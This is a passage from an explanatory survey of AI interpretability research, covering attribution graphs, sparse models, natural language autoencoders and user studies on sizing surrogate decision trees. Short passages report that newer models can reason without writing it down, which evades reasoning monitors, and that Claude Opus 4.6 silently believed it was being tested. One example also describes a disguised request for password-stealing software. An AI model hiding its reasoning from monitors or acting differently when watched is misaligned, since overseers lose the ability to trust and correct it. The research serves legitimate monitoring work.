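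The graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 has separate paths for the final digit and the approximate size of the sum. One path combines 6 and 9 to get a final digit of 5, and others estimate a total in the nineties, giving 95. Unlike the branches of a decision tree, the same parts can be used for many other sums. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2, so the graph is only a rough guide to the effects of such changes.

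### What the error terms hide

The error terms guarantee an exact match with the original model on the prompt, even if the transcoder is useless, so the match is no evidence that the graph explains anything. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the influence on the output passes through internal features.

The replacement score is the share of influence in a graph that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens, while completeness gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to important nodes. One example graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt are 0.37 and 0.78.

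An error term has no incoming arrows, so the graph cannot show what caused it. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Auditors often most want to understand unusual inputs like this, which a transcoder is also likely to reconstruct badly.

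Holding attention fixed also hides why the model attends to particular parts of the text. On the Aunt Sally text, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

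The graph can also misdescribe steps it does cover. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the single-layer transcoders show a chain of seven steps in which similar Copenhagen features activate one another. The cross-layer version collapses the chain into one step, which makes the graph easier to read but less faithful if the original model does work through a chain.

Ameisen and colleagues compared how the original model and its corrected replacement respond to the same internal change. One layer later, the responses had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, yet they did not help and made errors in the size of the response worse, so fidelity can improve while faithfulness declines.

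### Cutting a graph to a readable size

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. The table shows the result for one acronym prompt at four settings.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

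Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.43 points of completeness per node, on a scale of 100. The next 82 nodes add 0.16 points each, and the last 99 add only 0.04 each. The default of 55 nodes is the best of the four sizes if the smallest gain that would justify an extra node for a reader is between 0.16 and 0.43 points.

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a small diagram of the parts they find most important. These diagrams are the easiest version to read, but the researchers chose not to measure their fidelity, or how much of the model's behaviour they explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues describe the diagrams as simplified stories of an already limited understanding.

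### Training a language model with few connections

Developers can train a model to be easier to take apart, rather than simplifying it after training, much as tree regularisation trains a network so that a small decision tree can approximate it. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

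They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it with every other part frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on that circuit.

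The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal forward, so the model closes the string with the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Averaging dilutes the signal as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model add an extra bracket to a simple list. Both predictions were right, which supports the explanation more strongly than reproducing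 known outputs alone would.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect such models will never match the most capable ones. Each circuit they explained in detail took about a day of a researcher's work, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple.

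To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the existing model, the existing model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The results are promising but preliminary, since they cover only one four-layer model and two tasks.

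Some researchers now doubt that ordinary neurons need this much untangling. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of neuron signals in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though the figure depends on what counts as one job. Studying neurons directly would remove the reconstruction error, but readers would still have to choose among an enormous number of neurons and connections.

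### Explaining a closed model with an open one

All these methods need access to the model's internals. Outsiders who use a closed model through its developer's interface see only the model's output text or, at best, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They could study an open model instead and assume that the closed one works the same way.

Chlenski and colleagues tested this assumption in the comparison of eleven models described earlier, where the models agreed more on answers than on which sentences mattered. They agreed even less on which single words mattered. The median squared correlation between the models' responses was 0.45 when the researchers deleted sentences and 0.17 when they deleted one word at a time. The sentence figure is well above the 0.175 they got by shuffling the responses, but well below the 0.913 or more they got from repeated measurements of the same responses.

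The open models' attention fell on much the same parts of the text, with a median squared correlation of 0.90. Yet one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how deletions affected another model's answer. Deleting a sentence also changed the models' internal activity by similar amounts (0.84), but how directly the change pointed towards "yes" or "no" differed widely between models (0.20). Chlenski and colleagues conclude that two models may rely on different evidence even if their predictions or internals match.

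An open model can still help explain a closed model's answers on some prompts. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most affected GPT-4o's answer. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method that counted shared words. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its predictions were reliable.

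These tests cover questions with a few fixed answers, not open-ended writing. They also exclude the Claude and GPT-5 models, which don't provide token probabilities.

### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved more practical than giving a complete account, which has been difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

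Lindsey also sees this work as urgent because developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may leave out what a monitor needs to see.

The translation tool in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two adapted copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a passage of text. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the following error small:

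$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the activation, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. Training a sparse autoencoder penalizes each active feature, whereas this system has to fit all the information about the activation into a readable passage. In safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the passages revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

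However, the training rewards text for helping the reconstructor identify the activation, not directly for being true. A false statement can help if the verbalizer uses it consistently, like a code word. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the passages make false claims about the model's input at a rate that does not fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) finds that training makes the passages more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details.

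Chen traces part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations that are always +1 or −1, equally often, and another fits activations spread in a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average error, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards text for indicating the whole range of activations that fit it. On three families of open models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

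More training can also make the tool worse at its intended job. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the passages could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled the model, or expose an invented result. Scores on every test improved early in training, but some later fell, so developers can't use reconstruction error alone to decide when to stop training.

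Lindsey says that Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods, and an auditor should do the same before treating a passage as evidence of what the model was doing.

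## Testing how much detail non-experts can use

An engineer can measure a tree's fidelity without involving readers, by comparing its predictions with the network's. But whether the tree is too large depends on the people who read it, so finding out requires an experiment in which they use it.

### Measuring what readers understand

Experimenters usually give participants one of three tasks. In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the network's output. For example, given the six-leaf loan tree and an applicant with a steady income, high debt and a clean record, they should answer "approve". In counterfactual simulation, they look for a change to the input that would alter the output, such as giving this applicant a poor record. In verification, they see an input and a proposed output, and check whether the explanation supports that output.

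The experimenter has to decide whether to score participants' answers against the tree or the network. Scoring against the tree measures only how well participants read it, while scoring against the network also costs them marks wherever the tree is wrong about the network.

Accuracy alone may not show how hard an explanation is to use, because careful participants can avoid mistakes by taking longer. Experimenters therefore also record response times and often ask about cognitive load, the mental effort of using an explanation. A common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which includes separate ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration.

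People's preferences among explanations are poor evidence of what they understand, though asking for preferences would be easier than testing understanding. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that its goal was to enable end users to understand, trust and manage AI systems. The programme's user studies had 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised, according to slides on the National Academies website.

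*Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (Zhang, Hall and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results of the programme's 11 studies. Most participants liked the explanations and found them useful, but the explanations often overloaded them with information. Many tasks were also so easy that an explanation could not improve performance. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked. The reports of overload don't show how much detail is too much, because the programme did not systematically compare different types of explanation.

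Trust is no better as a measure, since a misleading surrogate may lead people to trust a network, as it led the law students to trust the bail model.

### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues measured which kinds of complexity slowed readers the most. They built on *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which was by largely the same team and covered only verification.

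Lage and colleagues wrote sets of if-then rules by hand instead of extracting them from a network. Participants used the rules to recommend meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers varied the number of rules, the length of each rule's output, and how often the same condition appeared. They also varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that several rules share. For example, a set of loan rules might define "settled" as "steady income or clean record" and then use "settled" in other rules.

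The table gives the estimated extra time for each change, based on correct answers only.

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Defining concepts separately instead of inside the rules | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
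| Counterfactual task instead of forward simulation | 21.0 s | 13.7 s |

The last row comes from the experiment on length. Concepts and the counterfactual task had statistically significant effects in both settings. Length had significant effects in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either.

Going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. This is partly because participants had to work out every concept to reach the answer but could skim most of the rules. Similarly, readers of a tree must answer every question on one path but can ignore the other branches. If the delays are also similar, an extra question on the path will take more time than an extra leaf elsewhere. This supports penalising the average path length, as Wu and colleagues did, for trees whose readers look up one decision at a time.

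Surprisingly, participants were slower when a concept had its own name and definition. Lage and colleagues suggest that working through one long line may be quicker than finding and combining two short ones. Moving a complicated condition out of a decision tree and into a glossary could therefore make the tree slower to use.

None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that detail does no harm, because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy was much lower when they imposed time limits in pilot studies. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because they excluded those who failed the practice questions. Many of those people were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have been the readers whom a long explanation would confuse most. Lage and colleagues cite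 an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which longer explanations did make a model harder to simulate accurately.

Zhang and colleagues tested decision trees directly by asking 57 psychology students to identify a wine's region from seven measurements. They told the students that an AI could do this almost perfectly. Each student had a tree of depth 1, 2 or 3, or no tree, and classified 60 wines with feedback after each answer, then 60 without.

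Students with a tree were clearly more accurate than those without one, but accuracy was very similar at all three depths. Decisions took roughly three times as long with a tree of depth 3 as with one of depth 1. This is about what one would expect if every question took the same time, but most of the increase came between depths 2 and 3.

The similar accuracy doesn't show that the extra questions were useless. After a pilot, Zhang and colleagues had made the task easier by removing one of the three regions and six of the 13 measurements. The students then did so well that a deeper tree could have helped them only a little. With about 14 students per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so these results are little evidence of how well people could use a tree with 50.

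### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

There are two ways to shorten an explanation, and they affect readers differently. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) defines soundness as how truthful each part of an explanation is, and completeness as how much of the system the explanation describes. Explaining a complicated model with a simpler one reduces soundness, while describing only some of the model's reasoning reduces completeness.

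For the loan network, "applicants with a steady income get approved" is unsound, because the network refuses one in four of them. "Applicants with a steady income and low debt get approved" is sound but incomplete, because it covers only two of the eight cases. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, define completeness differently, as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour, which is closer to soundness as defined here.

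Kulesza and colleagues varied both properties in explanations of a music recommender. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a computing background each listened to up to eight songs, read printed explanations, and said why they thought the system had chosen each song. Each person received one of four sets of explanations.

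| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | System's confidence, overview of the process |
| Medium | Medium | One tree fitted to the 100 trees' outputs | 10 | System's confidence |
| High | Low | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | None |
| Low | High | One-question tree fitted to the same outputs | 15 | System's confidence, overview of the process |

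The two fitted trees are surrogates in the usual sense, except that they imitate an ensemble instead of a network.

The researchers expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. They scored each participant's understanding of how the system worked (their "mental model") by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones. People with the fullest explanations got three of the four highest scores, and most people with the medium explanations scored near the bottom.

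Completeness seems to have helped more than soundness. Participants with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 song features correctly and 4.6 incorrectly, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the others. Those who saw the 100-tree explanations were more often uncertain or needed more details, and without the additional information their mental models were among the worst. An accurate but complicated diagram is apparently hard to use without seeing how it fits into the whole system.

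Oversimplifying caused other problems. One participant with a one-question tree could not understand why it only ever mentioned loudness. This group gave the three lowest trust ratings, and Kulesza and colleagues report that very low soundness went with greater mental demand. The group still had the second-best average mental model and felt the explanations were worth the effort, so the overview of the process may have made up for some of what the tree lacked.

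Zhang and colleagues also found that students trusted the AI most when they had a tree of depth 3. Those with a tree of depth 1 or 2 tended to trust it less than those with no tree. The students may have recognised that the small trees were too simple. But Zhang and colleagues point out that students who had worked hard to follow a deep tree may instead not have wanted to believe that the AI was untrustworthy.

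Participants in the music study were poor judges of what their explanations lacked. Kulesza and colleagues asked them to rate separately whether the explanations were sound (accurate) and complete (included everything important). The two ratings differed by an average of 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People with sound but incomplete explanations and people with complete but unsound ones both rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete. An engineer can't rely on readers to notice that a tree leaves out a feature.

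The study is too small to show how large a tree should be. Each group had four or five people, so one unusual participant could change the ranking. The most complete explanations added an overview and more listeners rather than more branches, and even the fullest version showed only four of the 100 trees for each song. The scoring also put readers of the fitted trees at a disadvantage because it counted "the computer followed a single path through a decision tree" as a mistake, although a reader of one tree could reasonably believe this. The scores therefore measure whether people knew how the system worked, which is closer to faithfulness than to fidelity. People with low scores might still have predicted the system's choices well.

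### Separating the reader's errors from the tree's

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) measured prediction directly, with 340 participants and more than 27,000 trials. They trained one neural network to judge the quality of wine and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each from six features. One group of participants saw a decision tree of depth 2 or 3 as the explanation, another saw a linear model with three or six weights, and a third saw both kinds on different trials.

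Participants first tried to predict the network's output for 40 inputs, then to change its output for another 40 by altering one feature. They could see the explanation on some trials and had to remember it on others. The researchers chose the inputs so that every surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them.

With the tree in view, participants predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7% of the time and the wine network's 74.8%. When they had to work from memory, both figures fell to 63.9%. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study also became less accurate when the researchers took their trees away. Participants who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view.

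Neither type of explanation was better overall. On mushrooms, where the features' effects were less linear, participants scored 13 points higher with the tree than with the weights when they could see the explanation. On wine, they scored 8 points higher with the weights than with the tree when they worked from memory.

The larger explanations were not significantly harder to use than the smaller ones. The researchers kept fidelity at 90% for both sizes, so any difference would have come from the effort of reading. However, some conditions may have had as few as 20 participants, and the trees differed by only one level.

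The results also make it possible to estimate how often participants misread the tree. Suppose a network has two possible outputs, a tree has fidelity *F*, and a reader gives the same answer as the tree with probability *q*. The reader matches the network either by following the tree when it is right or by misreading it when it is wrong. If misreadings are equally likely in both situations, the reader's accuracy is

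$$A = Fq+(1-F)(1-q)=\frac12+2\left(F-\frac12\right)\left(q-\frac12\right)$$

With *F* at 0.9, an accuracy of 78.7% implies *q* is about 86%, and an accuracy of 74.8% implies about 81%. Participants' answers therefore differed from the tree's output on 14% to 19% of inputs, while the tree's output differed from the network's on only 10%. These are rough estimates, because participants also received feedback and may have learned when to ignore the tree.

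Other readers may do worse. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test, almost half of everyone they recruited, but a bank can't exclude applicants who don't understand its diagram.

Changing the output was much harder than predicting it. On the wine data, participants with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and those with trees only 26.8%. Some failures probably came from the surrogate, because a participant who reads the tree correctly may move a feature just past the threshold when the network's boundary lies further away. Computer simulations of the participants succeeded more often when they made larger changes, which supports this explanation. A fidelity of 90% does not rule out this problem. Before telling applicants to act on a tree, an engineer should run the changes it suggests through the network and count how many alter the decision.

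People also take shortcuts. In interviews with 24 students, some said that they simply repeated a change they had made earlier, although it might not work for the new input. Bin Rawshan and colleagues included this habit in CoXAM, a computer model of how people use explanations. CoXAM chooses among ways of reasoning by giving each one the value

$$V = P(\text{success})-\gamma T$$

where *T* is the expected time and *γ* is how much the person minds spending it. It estimates that people with trees used the shortcut on about 43% of the counterfactual trials. It also suggests why someone who has seen both types of explanation might prefer tracing a tree, at about nine seconds, to a slightly more accurate method that uses weights and takes 11.

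CoXAM's average accuracy was typically within about two percentage points of people's for forward simulation and within 5.5 for counterfactual simulation. The researchers had fitted it to the same participants, so it may match people less closely for new readers or larger trees. They recommend using it to improve a draft explanation before testing it with people, not to replace those tests.

### Concepts that readers already know

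The number of questions in a tree is only a rough guide to its difficulty, because some questions are much easier to understand than others. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) studied this with 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each of 1,250 participants saw political posts ranked by one of the algorithms, with no explanation. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

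Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm's behavior only if it meets three conditions. The idea behind the algorithm must come readily to mind, it must be a single coherent idea, and the algorithm must apply it much as the person would. Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

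The algorithm's internal complexity mattered far less. A deep learning model ranked posts by severe toxicity, and participants could predict its rankings well because they already knew what a toxic post looked like. They did poorly with an algorithm that only counted first-person pronouns, because few people thought of pronouns.

The size of the gap depends partly on the researchers' choices. They decided which algorithms met the conditions, and made some fail by adding random noise that nobody could have predicted. Participants also had to discover each rule for themselves. A one-sentence explanation would probably have made the pronoun algorithm easy to predict, so the result doesn't show that people can't use an unexpected rule once they're told it.

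Some participants predicted well without understanding the algorithm correctly. One put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. About 8% of participants scored at least 80% with an idea that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. Their ideas were like surrogates with high fidelity and low faithfulness. They could fail if, for example, the link between length and popularity changed. A test of understanding should therefore include inputs that break the usual correlations.

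These results fit with Lage and colleagues' experiments, where readers had to learn arbitrary definitions and found explanations with new concepts much harder to use. A familiar concept needs no definition and can replace many smaller questions. A tree that explains a content filter might test whether a post is abusive instead of checking for 20 different words. This helps only if the network treats posts as abusive in roughly the cases where readers would. The engineer can check this by asking a sample of readers which posts are abusive and comparing their answers with how the network treats the same posts. Familiarity also depends on the audience, since a doctor may recognize a group of symptoms as one disorder when a patient would not.

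### Choosing a size

The formula for a reader's accuracy gives a way to compare a small tree with a large one. If a small tree has a fidelity of 80% and readers follow it correctly 95% of the time, their predictions will match the network's in 77% of cases. A larger tree with a fidelity of 90% will do better if readers follow it correctly more than about 84% of the time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants followed trees of depth 2 or 3 correctly in roughly 81% to 86% of cases, so either the small tree or the larger one could do better.

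In the loan example, people who read the one-question tree perfectly still match the network in only 75% of cases. The six-leaf tree is better for anyone who can follow it more than 75% of the time. A bank that gave people the smaller tree to spare them the effort would leave most of them with a worse idea of how it makes decisions.

The engineer needs to measure *q* for the intended readers. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 85% and 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 250 answers for each tree. Thirteen people answering 20 questions each would supply that many, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so a real test needs more people. The test should use the same time limit and task as the real situation. If applicants will use the tree to decide what to change, a good score on forward simulation is not enough.

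The claim that detail overwhelms people is most convincing when readers have little time, need to remember the explanation, or need to learn new concepts to use it. A nurse who has 20 seconds to check an alert may do better with a shallow tree, even if its fidelity is lower. The claim is much weaker for someone who can study the tree for several minutes. Readers can look at a printed tree one question at a time, so the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory is no reason to limit the tree to seven leaves.

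None of these experiments establishes a maximum size. They tested surrogate trees only up to about depth 3, and the fullest explanation in the music study was a small sample of a much larger model. A tree with hundreds of leaves may well be too much for a non-expert who has to understand all of it, but someone who needs only a single path might be able to use it. The designer should therefore limit depth for an applicant, who needs one path, and the total number of leaves for an auditor, who needs the whole tree.

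When the largest usable tree still has low fidelity, it is better to leave gaps in it than to fill them with guesses. In the loan example, a tree that uses only income and debt can output "approve" when both are good, "refuse" when both are bad, and "depends on the repayment record" otherwise. It gives a definite output for half of the applicants and is right about all of them. If it had to approve or refuse everyone, it would be wrong about a quarter of all applicants. Kulesza and colleagues' results suggest that readers also need to know what is missing. The designer can provide the missing detail on request, an approach called progressive disclosure.

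## Presenting detail without overloading the reader

Once an engineer has chosen a surrogate tree, someone has to decide how to display it. A bank could print a tree with 64 leaves as one diagram, or show each applicant a single path and put the rest behind a button. The tree's fidelity is the same either way, but the diagram shows all 63 questions to an applicant who may need only six.

A fair comparison of an interactive display and a static page gives both groups the same information about the network. Otherwise, people who use the display may understand the network better simply because they were given more information.

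### From one path to the whole tree

Progressive disclosure means showing a short summary first and more detail on request. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) traces the idea to early word processors and the Xerox Star, one of the first computers with a graphical interface, and recommends it for explaining intelligent systems. In one of its examples, a predicted risk score appears with a short written explanation, and the reader can open a chart of the features that contributed most.

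A surrogate tree divides naturally into three layers:

1. The path for one case. An applicant whose only strength is a steady income would read: "The network refused this application because debt is high and the repayment record is not clean. Fixing either one would have been enough."
2. The top questions. For the loan tree, this could be the version that asks only about income and debt, and answers "depends on the repayment record" when those two conflict.
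3. The full tree with its known errors. This layer includes the fidelity report and marks the leaves where the tree and the network disagree most.

The saving depends on how many readers stop early, since someone who opens everything saves nothing. Suppose every path in the 64-leaf tree has six questions, and the middle layer shows the tree's top seven. If one reader in five opens the middle layer and one in twenty opens the full tree, the average reader sees 6 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.05 × 63 questions, or about 11.

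Designers who divide an explanation into levels of detail still have to decide what to include. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) describes explanations of an intelligent tutoring system that were meant to be sound and complete without being overwhelming. The designers relied mainly on several levels of detail to achieve this, but left some of the system's workings out of the first version because including them would have made it too complicated.

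### What belongs on the first screen

In the example above, 19 readers in 20 never see a warning that appears only beside the full tree. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen argues in *Progressive Disclosure*, a more recent essay with the same title, that hiding the wrong things is worse than hiding nothing. He recommends using data on how often people need each item to decide what to show first. This rule makes sense for buttons in a word processor but is a poor one for warnings, which few readers need but which matter a great deal to those few.

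Designers also find it hard to guess what readers will consider essential. *Better Together?* (2024) gave novices explanations of an AI system at three levels, with the more detailed and difficult material on the second and third. Some participants said the information most critical to them was on the third level.

Moving everything to the front makes the opening long, and readers may skip it. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care and found that nurses skip long texts. They propose layers of detail that the user opens, but did not test whether this helps.

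A reasonable rule for a surrogate tree is to show, beside the decision path, any information that could change what the reader does next. For example, if the tree and the network agree on only 60% of the cases that reach a leaf, an applicant should see that figure before acting on the explanation.

### Whether detail in steps is less work

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, studied progressive disclosure with 32 participants. The explanations they tested described the data used to train an AI system, including where the data came from and its intended use. They did not describe how the system reached its outputs, so the results may not carry over to surrogate trees.

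Anik and Bunt compared a summary with a detailed explanation, each with and without progressive disclosure. Participants used the explanations to assess AI systems. Those given more detail reported more trust, a stronger sense that the system was fair, and better understanding. Participants preferred the detailed version, although it increased their cognitive load. Progressive disclosure made people feel that they had learned more, but it did not effectively reduce the load.

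Anik's web page about the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), gives a more encouraging account. It reports that detailed explanations in steps led to the best critiques of the AI system, with a workload comparable to that of summaries, and that participants preferred summaries. Both the workload result and the preference conflict with the abstract of the published paper, which is more authoritative. Anik and Bunt (2026) repeat the paper's version in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that steps let people absorb full detail with about as much effort as a summary takes.

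One possible reason is that participants had to assess a whole system, which gave them a motive to open everything. An applicant who wants one reason for one refusal might stop after the path and save some effort. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest saving. If each person saw only one version, according to the web page, the test of progressive disclosure compared two groups of about 16 people. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large.

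The extra effort was bearable. Anik and Bunt report an average load of 3.5 on a seven-point scale for detailed explanations. They worry more that participants overestimated their understanding. Participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others, so a person could become confident after reading only what fitted a first impression. The study can't show whether participants overestimated their understanding, because it tested understanding by asking them to list a system's strengths and weaknesses, and different people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information.

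Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared another kind of step-by-step presentation in DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts used three explanations of a model:

- a chart of how its output changes with one feature
- a ranking of the features by how much the model's performance depends on them
- a breakdown of a single prediction into contributions from each feature

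Half of each group produced and studied the explanations one at a time, and the other half produced all three and studied them together.

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two workflows, but with only ten people in each, the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations. Everyone also had to work through all three explanations, so the study tested their order and not the option to leave detail closed. At least 80% of participants completed each task, but this is weak evidence of understanding.

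Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts did, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Experts were more critical of missing detail, so one starting view may not suit both groups. A bank could show applicants the decision path first and its own analysts the full tree, with a link between the two.

### How much control to give the reader

Progressive disclosure lets readers control how much they see. Some interfaces also let them change how the software generates the explanation. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested this with 64 non-experts in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, a 2026 paper from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The explanations were counterfactuals, which are small changes to an input that would alter a model's output.

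Kölmel and colleagues kept the information equivalent across three versions of the interface, all of which let participants generate new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. In the first version, the settings stayed fixed, and in the second, the computer varied them at random. In the third, participants chose how much weight to give each feature and which features to exclude.

Objective understanding and satisfaction did not differ between the three groups. People who controlled the settings reported the most mental demand and frustration, while those with fixed settings felt they understood the most. With about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a small improvement in understanding.

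Kölmel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which sliders did improve understanding, though people took longer. They suggest that such gains may come partly from extra information in the interactive version. They add that people need an idea to test before they can make good use of settings, and a newcomer may not have one. To open the next layer of a tree, the reader only has to want to know more. A bank should therefore offer applicants a "show more" button before sliders for the tree's depth or the size of a local surrogate's neighbourhood.

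### What readers add to a partial explanation

A path leaves out most of the tree, and readers may guess at the rest. For example, they may wrongly assume that the first question matters most, as Bell and colleagues' participants often did with whole trees.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this habit by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. A neural network had scored a fictional applicant, Alex, for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time. One showed how much each feature had contributed, another gave the smallest changes that would reach a higher score, and the third showed with curves how the score would vary with each feature.

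For every explanation, the interviewer asked which features mattered most, whether a certain feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. No single explanation contained the answers to all four questions. Participants usually read the stated information correctly but rarely noticed when an answer was missing. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important. Four inferred which way to change a feature from its current contribution, although the contribution doesn't show this.

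Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide how the software produced them, yet a reader needs some of those details to know which conclusions are safe to draw.

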